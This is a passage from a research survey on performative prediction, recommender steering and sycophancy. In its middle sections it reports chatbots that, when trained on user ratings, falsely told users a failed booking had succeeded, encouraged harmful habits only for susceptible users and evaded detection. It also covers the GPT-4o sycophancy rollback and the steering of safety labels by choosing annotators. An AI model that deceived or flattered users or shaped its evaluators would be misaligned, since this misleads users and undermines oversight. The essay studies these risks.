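The total is −0.12, so a method that minimises performative risk will raise the forecast. Plain retraining ignores the second part. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), explains this for a version that takes one small step at a time. Retraining treats each new population as if the model had not influenced it. In this example, it makes the error slightly worse each round, because the users become more mixed as the forecast follows them.

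Retraining doesn't always settle down, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that it must if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the population moves for a given change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves, and β measures how strongly the loss's slope responds to changes in the data. For the site, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.8, so the condition holds. The condition would fail if users responded more than one for one to the forecast.

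A stable model can still do harm. If a lender bases its interest rates on predicted risk, retraining can settle on a model that correctly predicts defaults that those rates helped to cause. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because there is never a reason to doubt a stable model in the data it produces.

A predictor can also come to exploit its influence without being trained to. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists several ways this could happen. For example, a model might search for the prediction with the best expected score, or developers might train several models and keep the best performer. An ordinary trial of two models can have the same effect. If the site tests each model on its own group of users for long enough that their tastes change, the model that gives everyone genre A wins, with an error of 10% against 25%. The trial then selects the model that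 steered its users, even though neither model was trying to.

### Trying out models on people

A site can check that a model is stable using only data on its current users. To find the optimal model, it also has to know how people would respond to models it has never used. It can learn this through exploration, which means trying some of those models out.

The site could try forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 and see 42% and 58% of users click. If it assumes that the response follows a straight line, it can work out the whole distribution map from these two trials, including the 90% who would click under a forecast of 1. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a general version of this method. The learner deploys a range of models, uses the results to estimate the distribution map, and then looks for the model with the lowest performative risk under that estimate. If the assumed form of the map is wrong,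 more data won't remove the resulting error.

Bandit methods need fewer assumptions but usually more trials. Each trial gives more information here than it would with slot machines, because after deploying one model, a site can calculate how every other model would have done on the same users. Suppose the site also knows that switching to a certain untried model can change that model's error by at most 10 percentage points. If the untried model has an error of 45% on today's users, its error after deployment will be at least 35%. A site that already has a model with an error of 25% can rule it out without deploying it.

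The same kind of exploration can help a learner change people in a useful way. In *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction*, Bracale, Maity and colleagues (2025) use an economic model in which an employer hires everyone who passes a skills test, and workers decide whether to pay for training. The employer doesn't know what training costs each worker, but can try different pass marks and see how many people train.

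Suppose the job pays 100 and workers' training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100. With a low pass mark, 90% of trained workers and 60% of untrained ones pass. Training then raises a worker's expected pay by 30, so the 30% of workers whose training costs less than that get trained. With a higher pass mark, 80% of trained workers and 20% of untrained ones pass, and 60% of workers get trained. Suppose the employer gains 1 from each trained worker it hires and loses 1 from each untrained one.

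| For every 100 applicants | Trained workers hired | Untrained workers hired | Employer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pass mark, 30 train | 27 | 42 | −15 |
| High pass mark, if still only 30 trained | 24 | 14 | 10 |
| High pass mark, 60 train | 48 | 8 | 40 |

Sorting the same workers better accounts for 25 of the total improvement of 55, and getting more of them to train accounts for the other 30. The workers bear some of the cost, since 12 of the 60 who pay for training don't get the job.

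These examples are hard to classify by the criterion that exploring means gathering information and evaluator shaping means changing the standard. The site's trial forecasts gathered information about the world, but that information was about how strongly the site could influence its users. It wouldn't help the site if its score counted only how well it predicted people as they were before the trials. The trials also changed what some people clicked, which ordinary active learning doesn't do.

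But the employer's information about training costs is also useful mainly for changing people, and the employer hasn't changed its standard. It still wants workers who can do the job, and more people now can. Whether a learner has gathered information is therefore less decisive than the criterion suggested. When the information is about how people respond, we also need to know what the learner will use it for, and whether that use changes what counts as success.

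### A warning that should prove wrong

Krueger and colleagues' example of a collision alarm shows how badly things can go if a predictor gets no credit for changing people. Suppose a car is heading for a likely crash on 100 occasions. Without a warning, 90 of these would end in a crash. If the alarm sounds in time, drivers brake and only 5 do. Suppose also that the alarm is scored on whether its prediction comes true, with silence counted as a prediction of no crash.

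| What the alarm does | Crashes | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds in time | 5 | 95 |
| Stays silent | 90 | 90 |
| Sounds too late for the driver to brake | 90 | 10 |

The useful alarm has the worst score, and a completely useless alarm has the best. Under the earlier split, the useful alarm has a learning term of 0.10, because 10 of the 100 crashes it predicted wouldn't have happened even without it. Its steering term is +0.85, because changing the data in the way its buyers wanted raised its measured error.

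One solution is to score the alarm differently. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) points out that the loss in performative prediction can reward good outcomes as well as accurate forecasts. If the loss counts crashes, the alarm that sounds in time to prevent them scores best by a wide margin. The paper's main example is the early-warning systems that American schools use to identify students who may drop out. A school that acts on a warning is trying to keep the student enrolled, which would make the prediction false.

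Another solution is to keep accuracy as the score but change what the model predicts. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) proposes that models used in such decisions should predict the counterfactual outcome, which for the alarm means what would happen if it did not sound. The alarm that sounds in time is then right on 90 of the 100 occasions, and sounding late would not raise its score. But nobody sees what would have happened without the warning. A carmaker can estimate it from simulations or from older cars without alarms, but switching off alarms at random to find out would be unethical.

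### When tastes are data and when they are the standard

The alarm changes how people drive, but the standard of avoiding crashes stays the same. Tastes are harder to classify because they can be data in one system and the standard in another.

A bakery that forecasts croissant sales uses its customers' tastes as data, and its forecast is good if it has enough croissants and few left over. If the bakery puts the croissants in the window and then sells as many as it predicted, it has steered its customers but hasn't changed what counts as a good forecast. For a news site that promises readers the stories they want, however, the readers' tastes are the standard. If the site makes readers want genre A because genre A is easy to predict, its error falls even though it hasn't become any better at finding what they wanted.

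Many recommenders treat users' tastes both as outcomes to predict and as facts to learn. The engineers may see a click as an outcome to predict, while the company tells users that it is learning what they like. Lower prediction error is good evidence for the company's claim only if the system didn't produce the tastes it now predicts. The same ambiguity arises in riggable learning, where a parent's answer can be evidence about the right goal or can decide the goal.

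This doesn't mean a recommender should keep people's tastes as they are. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between giving a system no reason to change preferences and giving it a reason to preserve them. They generally prefer the first, because good arguments and evidence also change people's minds, and a system that worked to prevent this would be manipulative too. A news site may publish an article that gets someone interested in chess. The worry is about a site that scores better because the reader has become more predictable.

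Elections are a clear case in which people's preferences are the standard. Suppose voters like to back a winner, so a forecast of 45% for a candidate leads to a 45% vote and a forecast of 55% leads to a 55% vote. Either forecast would be exactly right, and a forecaster who chose between them would be choosing the winner. Kehrenberg and colleagues advise against using the methods they survey to make election forecasts more accurate. They would prefer a simple forecast that outsiders can check and that isn't designed to manipulate voters.

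### How much can platforms steer?

A predictor can gain from steering only if it can move people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review a measure of this ability called *performative power*, which is the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause through its available actions. Under certain conditions, a firm's gain from steering is at most a constant times its performative power, so a firm with none has to rely on learning. In one simple economic model, competition between two firms with interchangeable services is enough to reduce this power to zero.

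Search engines have considerable power over what people click. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, gave more than 80 people a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results. Over five months and about 57,000 searches, moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes above the results, clicks fell by 66%. Position has a smaller effect on clicks for advertisements. *Performative Power* (2022) uses earlier data to estimate that an advertisement gets 21% more clicks in the first slot than in the second.

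People's clicks depend on the order of the results as well as on their preferences, so a search engine that puts the result with the highest predicted chance of a click at the top also makes that prediction more likely to come true. But these experiments measured clicks on the page in front of the user. Someone who clicks the top result because of its position may have the same tastes the next day.

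There is much less evidence of lasting changes. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, most experiments in performative prediction take a real dataset and add an invented rule for how people respond. They know of no study that built a dataset by deploying a series of models and recording the population each one produced. Such a study would be slow, since loan applicants may take years to adapt to a new model, and it could be expensive or unethical.

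The closest example is a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. For a week in 2022, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, until one had appeared for each user. In a sample of 200,000 users, 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

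The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Treated users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%, and they were still using the app more several weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues call this "forced exploration". In their account, the recommender had shown some users too few celebrity videos to detect that those users liked them. The reminders produced the missing data, and the recommender then showed those users more celebrity content.

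If this is right, the recommender discovered a taste that people already had, so the extra use came from learning. But the reminders might also have created some of the interest in celebrities, in which case the extra use came partly from steering. Luo and colleagues argue that changes in what the platform recommended and differences between users help rule out simple persuasion or novelty. Their explanation predicts larger effects for users the recommender knew less about. Steering could produce the same pattern, though, because people who have seen few celebrity videos also have more room to acquire a taste for them.

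Under either explanation, people used the app more, which is the platform's main business measure, but the campaign failed at its own goal of getting them to sleep. The recommender learns from what people watch at two in the morning, and those records look much the same whether a viewer is glad to be awake or wishes they had gone to bed.

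## Have trained systems changed the standard they are judged by?

The short-video platform's records couldn't show whether its reminders had revealed an existing taste or created a new one. Such questions are easier to answer in a simulation, where researchers decide beforehand what a learner can change and then observe what it does. Simulated learners have changed their own data to score better and have exploited weaknesses in a fixed evaluator. There is much less evidence that any trained system has changed the standard it is judged by.

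### A prediction that pays off one step later

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) published the first tests of whether a learning method will exploit auto-induced distributional shift. In one test, a learner repeatedly predicted two random numbers, A and B, with no other information. Both average zero, and B always has a variance of 1. A has a variance of σ², unless the learner's previous prediction for B was above 0.5, in which case A is exactly zero.

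The score is the squared error, so the intended solution is to predict zero for both. Predicting 0.5 for B instead of zero adds 0.25 to the average error now. Going just above 0.5 also removes the variance of A on the next step. If σ² is 1, the exchange is a good one:

| Prediction for B | Average error on B | Average error on A, one step later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Just over 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

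Ordinary gradient descent almost never found this trick. It adjusts each prediction in the direction that would have reduced the latest error, and for B that direction is, on average, towards zero. The error on A depends on the previous prediction for B, which has already been made, so the calculation doesn't connect a lower error on A with the prediction that caused it. Plain retraining doesn't optimize for steering for much the same reason.

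*Population-based training* did find the trick. This method trains many learners in parallel, each on its own copy of the problem. At regular intervals it compares their latest scores and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including everything they have learned. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 for B has a lower error, so the method copies it regardless of why its error is low. Large populations failed the test more often because they were more likely to contain such a learner. Short intervals also led to more failures because they gave gradient descent less time to pull the prediction back towards zero.

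In a second test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should never cooperate, but population-based training again often produced agents that did.

Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the parent example, sometimes failed this test without any population. It learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only from starting conditions that the researchers chose to make this possible. The agent usually repeated its last move, so its records mostly contained cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. This made cooperation look better, even though defecting would earn half a point more on any given move.

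In both tests the learners changed only their data or circumstances. The scoring rule stayed the same throughout.

### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each user would click, and the site put one article at the top. Seeing the top article made users of that type more interested in similar articles. Users also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interested them.

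The researchers ran 20 recommenders with population-based training and 20 without it, and repeated the comparison 20 times. Population-based training raised accuracy faster. It also changed the mix of users and their interests faster, and moved those interests further from where they started. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the site.

More accurate recommendations could cause some of this by themselves, because users return more often to a site that interests them. The researchers therefore compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those with population-based training changed their users less than the others did when accuracy was below 60%, but more when it was above 60%, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could benefit from the shift. Moving learners between copies of the environment largely removed the problem in the two small tests, but it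 did not do so in the recommender experiment.

This is still evidence of changed data, since the score was always the accuracy of predicted clicks. The experiment was also designed so that every recommendation changes people. It shows that the choice of training method can increase such changes, but not how easily a real news site could change its readers.

### Training on a thumbs up

Language models made the question more pressing because people can rate each answer as they read it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to get good ratings from users played by other language models. They began with a model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, who gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and training made the approved kinds of answer more likely.

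In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error. Users tended to give a thumbs down when they heard about the error, but they couldn't see the booking system. After training, the chatbot often told them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a harmful habit and approved of answers that encouraged it. The chatbot learned to encourage the habit within a few rounds.

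Few real users would reward such encouragement, so the researchers reduced the share who did to 2%. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged harm only with them. If 98 users in 100 approve only of sound advice and the other two approve only of encouragement, a chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals, while one that can tell the users apart can get all 100.

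This also made the behaviour hard to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% of such users. Williams and colleagues tried using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

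These chatbots exploited a fixed evaluator. The simulated users' ratings came from a model that did not learn, and each conversation began afresh. One setting came closer to evaluator shaping. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience that could raise their later ratings in the same conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. It changed the user's situation to get a better rating, but the rule that turned good experiences into good ratings did not change. The researchers call this setting unrealistic.

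They didn't test real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult, but they cite a study from the same year by Wen and others. In that study, training on human feedback led models to mislead real people into approving wrong answers to factual and coding questions. Those models also exploited limits the evaluators already had.

Shaping a person's standard might take many conversations, so training that counts only immediate ratings could fail to reward it. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten turns, but the resulting behavior was hardly more harmful than with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a system would learn with a better method.

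### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because of its *sycophancy* (excessive agreement or flattery). *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks it probably added to the sycophancy.

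OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy then and decided to trust the users' response. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

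OpenAI had already admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In that account, the update exploited a weakness that users' ratings already had. The company, rather than the model, changed the reward, and the user trial then selected a flattering model much as population-based training selects a learner with a low error. OpenAI's account does not indicate that users came to want more flattery, and a few days would have been a short time for that to happen. The company's written rules for the model discouraged sycophancy throughout, so it could judge the update a mistake by a standard independent of the ratings.

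### Where flattery comes from

The GPT-4o case fits a common explanation that models learn to flatter because people reward it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The models learned first from general text, then from example answers, then from pairs of answers with one marked as better.

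Models were already sycophantic before the third stage, preference training, which suggests that preferences were not the main cause. On three benchmarks, models that had only seen example answers scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it the same or lower in the others. One model's agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% in a later stage of reinforcement learning, well after preference training, the stage usually blamed for sycophancy.

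These models learned from fixed sets of pairs, whereas OpenAI had added ratings from ChatGPT's own users, so the results don't contradict OpenAI's account. But they do show that flattery alone is weak evidence that a learner is exploiting its evaluators, because a model can also learn to flatter by imitating the answers its developers chose as examples.

Human preferences for agreeable answers are mixed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly answers agreed with users in three collections of human judgments. In one collection, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. The gaps were often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

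The researchers found a stronger effect without further training. Placing a description of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. A personalised assistant may therefore receive the kind of background information that Williams and colleagues' chatbot used to identify susceptible users.

### Does flattery change later judgments?

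People who like flattery will rate a flattering chatbot highly without changing their standard. Suppose someone gives an honest answer three stars and a flattering answer four. A chatbot that starts to flatter gains a star, but the user's standard is the same as before. If, after a month of flattery, the same person gave the honest answer two stars and the flattering answer five, their standard would have changed.

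Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who used the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports that a single conversation can reduce willingness to repair a conflict.

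This is good evidence that flattery changes how people judge themselves. Flattery could also change how they judge the chatbot, because someone who has become surer of being right may think better of an adviser who agrees. But the participants rated the chatbot only after talking to it, and each group rated different answers, so the higher ratings may just reflect an existing liking for flattery.

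Longer use provides a better test. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. At the end, people in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by an average of 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the flattering group.

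The flattered group was also slightly less satisfied with its real social contacts, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, although it spent about as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from a chatbot can lead people to expect more from friends and family. If so, the chatbot changed the standard by which people judge each other rather than the one by which they judge the chatbot.

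Over the three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, more so in the flattering group, even though it didn't change and kept no memory of earlier conversations. The users' standard may have shifted in the chatbot's favour, or they may have become better at explaining themselves to it. Other ratings of the chatbot, such as how good people felt afterwards, stayed level or fell slightly. The chatbot flattered people because the researchers had instructed it to. It learned nothing from the ratings, so it hadn't learned to change users to get higher ones.

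In a similar three-week study, *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people with a sycophantic chatbot increasingly turned to it with subjective questions about their lives. The increase among people with a balanced chatbot was smaller and could have been chance. A direct comparison found no difference between the two groups' trends, so they do not show that flattery made people more dependent, though it is easy to misread them that way.

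### Evidence that people resist flattery

The largest counter-evidence is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

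The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations compared with having no chatbot. The gap should have widened if people had simply absorbed the arguments, and 82% of the 249 researchers asked for a prediction had expected it to widen. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as with none.

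Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, so the useful information still gets through. This discounting may not fully protect them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who are idealised reasoners rather than real people. It finds that users who know a chatbot may be sycophantic are much less likely to spiral into a false belief, but that flattery still adds to the risk.

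The studies seem to disagree about whether people want flattery, but they compare different things. In an experiment reported in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed their opinions with an objective chatbot, an ordinary one or one of two flattering versions.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Flattering or not flattering | People trusted the flattering chatbot more |
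| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering, neutral or challenging | 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one |
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Objective, ordinary or flattering | People trusted the objective one less than the ordinary one, and the ordinary one about as much as the flattering ones |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary or more flattering | People found the more flattering one less useful and less enjoyable |

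People seem to like about as much flattery as ordinary chatbots already provide, which would give developers a reason to keep some flattery but little reason to add more. If flattery steadily made people want more of it, and companies trained their models to provide it, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 other models from 17 companies and found no such trend. This evidence is indirect, because companies have also been trying to reduce sycophancy since the GPT-4o update.

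### Standards that move the other way

People's standards for AI do change. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote for either one, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed in that time.

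For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, averaging about 17% over the whole period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that appeared often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. A change in who visited the site can't fully explain this, because individual voters also became harsher. The rise remained after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty and language of the questions.

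Their model of a vote shows how this can happen without changing which model wins. Let q₁ and q₂ be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and r the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter rejects both when the larger of q₁ and q₂ is below r. The ranking of the answers depends only on q₁ and q₂, so a higher r produces more rejections but needn't change the ranking. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed level. Voters may also have become better at noticing faults, which would lower q₁ and q₂ instead of raising r, and the two effects can't be distinguished using the votes alone.

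The likely cause is that better models kept arriving and people got used to them. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, but the site-wide share of "both are bad" votes was almost the same, at 20.6% compared with 19.4%. So AI systems probably did change their evaluators' standard here, but they did it collectively and in a way that lowered their approval. Causing this change would not have helped a learner get good ratings.

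*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that people grading a language model's answers revised their criteria as they read. The criteria came to depend on the model's behaviour, so even a careful evaluator may not start with a fixed standard. Such revisions can be sensible, because an answer may reveal a fault that nobody had thought to look for.

### The missing evidence

None of these studies documents a deployed learner that shifted its evaluators' standards because the shift improved its score. Users may prefer flattery, and their standards may drift for other reasons, even if no learner gained from changing them. The chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiment did not need to plan anything, since training only had to make successful answers more common. However, Højmark and Newman (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that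 a recent model has occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its conduct in training might shape later models.

An experiment could look for the missing evidence by randomly assigning users to a flattering or a neutral chatbot for several months. Both groups would rate the same set of old answers at the start and at the end. If the flattered users came to rate flattering answers more highly than the neutral group did, the chatbot would have changed their standard. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) similarly has people rate an unchanged idea twice, to separate better ideas from changing standards.

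The researchers would then have to find out whether a learner exploits this. They could train one copy of the chatbot only on immediate ratings and another on ratings the same users gave weeks later. If the second copy flattered users more, and the extra flattery disappeared when the later ratings came from people it had never talked to, that would suggest it had learned to benefit from changing its users. If the extra flattery remained, the second copy might just have learned what people value after a few weeks' thought.

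A company that already tests new models on small groups of users could run the first half of this experiment fairly easily, by mixing a few old answers in with the new ones. The second half would be harder to justify, because if the chatbot learned to change people's standards, some participants would leave the experiment with their standards changed.

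## Can the choice of whom to ask steer a judgment when every answer is honest?

A learner can influence how its work is judged by changing what people want, as a chatbot might do to its users. When people disagree, it can also do this without changing anyone, by choosing who judges what. The child who knew what each parent would answer did this by choosing which parent to ask. An active learner can look much the same from outside, because it too only selects questions and people, and every answer it gets may be honest.

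*Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) tests how far the choice of whom to ask can steer a judgment. The title refers to elections, where redrawing district boundaries can change who wins without changing any votes.

### Alice and Bob swap tasks

An organisation wants a model that predicts how its members would judge the safety of an AI assistant's answers. Nobody has time to judge every answer, so a *collector* decides who judges which. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob can each judge one answer, and there is one about health and one about politics. Suppose their past judgments suggest these chances that they will label an answer unsafe:

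| | Health answer | Politics answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 70% | 20% |
| Bob | 30% | 60% |

If Alice judges politics and Bob judges health, the collector can expect 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 unsafe labels. If they swap, it can expect 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. Either way, each person judges one answer and each answer has one judge. If Alice and Bob belong to the same demographic group, the mix of groups judging each answer is also the same, so an audit that only counts participation would not detect a problem.

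The swap works because Alice and Bob are strict about different subjects. If Bob were simply 10 percentage points likelier than Alice to label anything unsafe, swapping would gain nothing, because his extra strictness would count once wherever he went. In general, write the predicted judgment of person i on item p as a_i + b_p + e_ip, where a_i is the person's general strictness, b_p is how unsafe people generally find the item, and e_ip is whatever is particular to that person and that item. Let m_ip be 1 if the person judges the item and 0 if not. With each person's workload r_i and each item's number of judges k_p fixed, the predicted total is

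Σ r_i a_i + Σ k_p b_p + Σ m_ip e_ip.

The collector can change only the last sum.

### From assignments to a trained model

Liu, Guo and Conitzer's collector works in four steps:

1. It predicts how each person would judge each new item. The prediction starts from what people in general said about similar items, then adjusts for how far this person's past judgments differed from that.
2. It chooses the assignment with the highest predicted total, or the lowest, while keeping workloads, the number of judges per item and any demographic quotas fixed.
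3. It collects the real judgments of the people it chose and averages them for each item.
4. A separate model, the *scorer*, learns to predict these averages from the items' content, without knowing who the judges were.

The researchers compared this scorer with others trained on *blind assignments*, which met the same quotas but ignored everyone's judgments. They simulated the whole experiment on existing judgments, using each assignment to decide which ones the scorer would see.

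The DICES dataset contains people's judgments of how safe chatbot conversations are. The researchers used two splits of a 350-conversation version and two designs from a 990-conversation version, with three judges per item. The table shows how steering towards "unsafe" changed the share of new conversations that the scorer flagged, compared with the average of six blind assignments.

| Design | People | Judgments used in training | Change in unsafe flags, in percentage points | 95% interval |
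|---|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 104 | 312 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| Second split | 104 | 312 | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| Smaller 990 design | 144 | 432 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| Larger 990 design | 144 | 1,296 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The first result is less typical than it looks. In that split, steering raised the share of unsafe labels in the training data from about 35% to 44%. In the second split the share rose by almost as much, from 31% to 38%, but the number of flagged items hardly changed. The scorer flags an item when it estimates the chance of an unsafe judgment at above one half, so many items in the first split were probably close to that threshold. Two blind assignments in that split had already produced scorers that flagged 0% and 31% of conversations without any steering.

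The interval for the larger design includes zero, and the sign of the estimate depends on the baseline. Compared with the two blind assignments the researchers had tried first, steering *lowered* unsafe flags by 5.5 points.

Steering also made the scorer worse at ranking conversations in the two 990 designs. Its AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for the credit models, fell by 0.06 in the smaller design and 0.05 in the larger. AUC barely changed in the two splits of the 350-conversation version.

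A company that wanted its own chatbot to look safe would steer the other way, towards "safe", and the evidence that this works is weaker. In three of the four designs, it removed no flags because the comparison scorer had flagged nothing. In the fourth, larger design, it reduced flags by 3.9 points, with an interval that just includes zero.

The result is clearer in the second dataset, which contains 48 people's ratings of how hazardous short road videos looked. The collector assigned each person 18 of 288 training videos. Steering upwards raised the scorer's average rating of new videos by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, and raised the share of videos rated above 50 by 12.5 percentage points. Steering downwards lowered the average by 3.5 points and the share by 9.5 percentage points.

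Checking the scorer's accuracy might not expose the steering. Its mean squared error was 0.0419 after blind assignments, 0.0424 after downward steering and 0.0485 after upward steering, compared with 0.0497 for rating every video at the historical average. The scorer was only slightly better than that constant guess after upward steering, but after downward steering it was almost as accurate as after blind assignments.

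### What the collector has to know

In one control, the collector assigned people using someone else's history for each person, but the scorer still learned from the real judgments of the people chosen. On the road videos, using the right histories moved the average score 4.8 points further up, or 4.2 points further down, than using the wrong ones.

A stricter control kept each person's past deviations from the general view but shuffled which videos they belonged to. The shuffled histories still showed who tended to rate high or low, but not on which videos. With intact histories, the upward and downward scorers were 7.0 points apart. With shuffled histories, the gap averaged −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero. This matches the algebra, in which a person's general strictness cancels out.

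The collector also needs a fairly long record of each person's past ratings. The gap was 2.3 points with 16 ratings per person, 4.9 with 64, and 7.0 with all 288. With only 16, the researchers couldn't clearly distinguish the effect of the right histories from that of the wrong ones.

A collector who knew every answer in advance could do far more. In the first DICES split, the same people with the same workloads could have supplied almost entirely "safe" labels or almost entirely "unsafe" ones, depending on who judged which item. Liu, Guo and Conitzer also prove that 27 people can have fixed rankings of three options that let a collector produce any combination of majority results by choosing the one pair each person compares. These include a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The proof relies on close contests, in which 15 people prefer one option and 12 the other. If only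 four of the 27 preferred the less popular option, they could never form a majority of the nine people asked about that pair.

### Reserving assignments by a blind rule

One way to limit the collector is to let it choose only some of the assignments. On the road videos, the researchers fixed 432 of the 864 assignments by a rule that ignored everyone's judgments, and let the collector choose the rest. Everyone still rated 18 videos. The gap between the upward and downward scorers fell from 7.0 points to 2.8, and from 9.0 to 3.5 with a second type of image model.

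Reserving half of the assignments thus removed about 60% of the gap. This may be partly because a reserved assignment also takes a place the collector would have given to someone else. Once three people are due to rate a video, the collector can't add a fourth who would rate it higher.

The researchers also tried requiring each person to judge a fixed number of items from each group of similar content. This narrowed the gap on the road videos but not clearly on the conversations, where the groups may not have matched the subjects people disagreed about. Another approach keeps the assignments as they are and corrects the scorer afterwards, using a separate set of ratings. Matching the scorer's average to those ratings cut the rise in high-hazard flags from 12.5 points to 5.6. Adjusting the spread of its scores as well left no clear shift in either direction. This correction is only as reliable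 as the separate ratings, so the same collector shouldn't choose who supplies them.

### The same lever in honest hands

Many researchers select annotators for a good reason, which is that some people know more than others about a given subject. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the question and the person together. They extend the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula with a reliability β, which can differ by person and by topic:

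P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r₁ − r₂)).

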